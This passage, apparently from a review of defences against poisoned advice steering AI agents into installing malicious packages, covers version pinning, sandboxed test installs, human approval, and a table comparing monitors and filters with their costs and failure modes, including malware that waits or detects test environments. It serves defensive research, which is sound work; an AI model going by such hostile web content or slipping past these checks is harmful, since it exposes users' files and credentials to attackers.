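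A project can fix the exact version of each package it uses and record a fingerprint of the package's files, so that a later release can't replace it unnoticed. In the cryptocurrency attack, the malware arrived about a week after the package first appeared. A developer who had fixed both packages at their first-week versions would have avoided the malware, but one who fixed them at later versions would have kept it. Old versions can also have known flaws, so fixing versions works best with regular checks for security warnings.

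An agent can first test a package by installing it in a separate environment that has no access to the user's files or passwords. Code that tries to steal something there will find nothing of value, and the attempt may reveal the attack. Malware that waits for a week or recognises a test environment could still go undetected. Isolating a whole agent is harder, and Wu and colleagues left such systems out of their comparison because adapting existing agents to them takes too much work.

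**Human approval.** Asking the user to approve an install works only if the user has enough information to refuse. Bagmar and Saraf recommend showing any unusual server and listing everything a project file would install. They suggest letting packages from the official registry install with a warning about known flaws, but always requiring confirmation for an unknown server. When the advice comes from the web, showing the page where the agent found the package's name would also help.

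None of these studies measured how often people refuse a bad install. But every participant in Kao and colleagues' user study missed the malicious instructions, so a person's approval isn't a reliable safeguard by itself.

### How the options compare

The defences differ most in what someone has to know before they can work.

| Defence | What it assumes | Cost | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
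| Credibility labels (Pan and colleagues) | Someone can label documents correctly | Labelling and training | Small models answering questions |
| Training on false notices (Kanaan and colleagues) | New attacks resemble the training examples | Up to 14 points fewer genuine actions | Two small models with simulated tools |
| Reliability weights (Hwang and colleagues) | Records are accurate and errors independent | A separate answer from each source consulted | Mainly simulated sources |
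| SUPERVISOR (Wu and colleagues) | The harmful step conflicts with the task or known facts | 7.7% more time and 2.7 points fewer completed tasks | Attacks the same team designed |
| Fact-checking (Schlichtkrull) | Good evidence exists and the agent can find it | Extra searches and some rejected true claims | Correct fact-checks written in advance |
| Blocking forums (Zhang and colleagues) | False text appears only on blocked sites | Lost first-hand advice | Report quality in one system |
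| Pre-install program (Bagmar and Saraf) | The danger shows in the name, server, age or version | False alarms, at 0.5% for popular packages | 11 scenarios it was built for |

Developers can combine defences, but the benefit depends on whether they miss different attacks. If one check misses 20% of attacks and another misses 30%, only 6% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated. But if every attack that gets past the better check also gets past the other, 20% still get through. Two language models that read the same persuasive page may well make the same mistake.

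A model and a program are more likely to catch what the other misses if the program uses different information from the model. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the agents refused the package in the error message, while the program used a database to block the flawed versions that the agents had installed.
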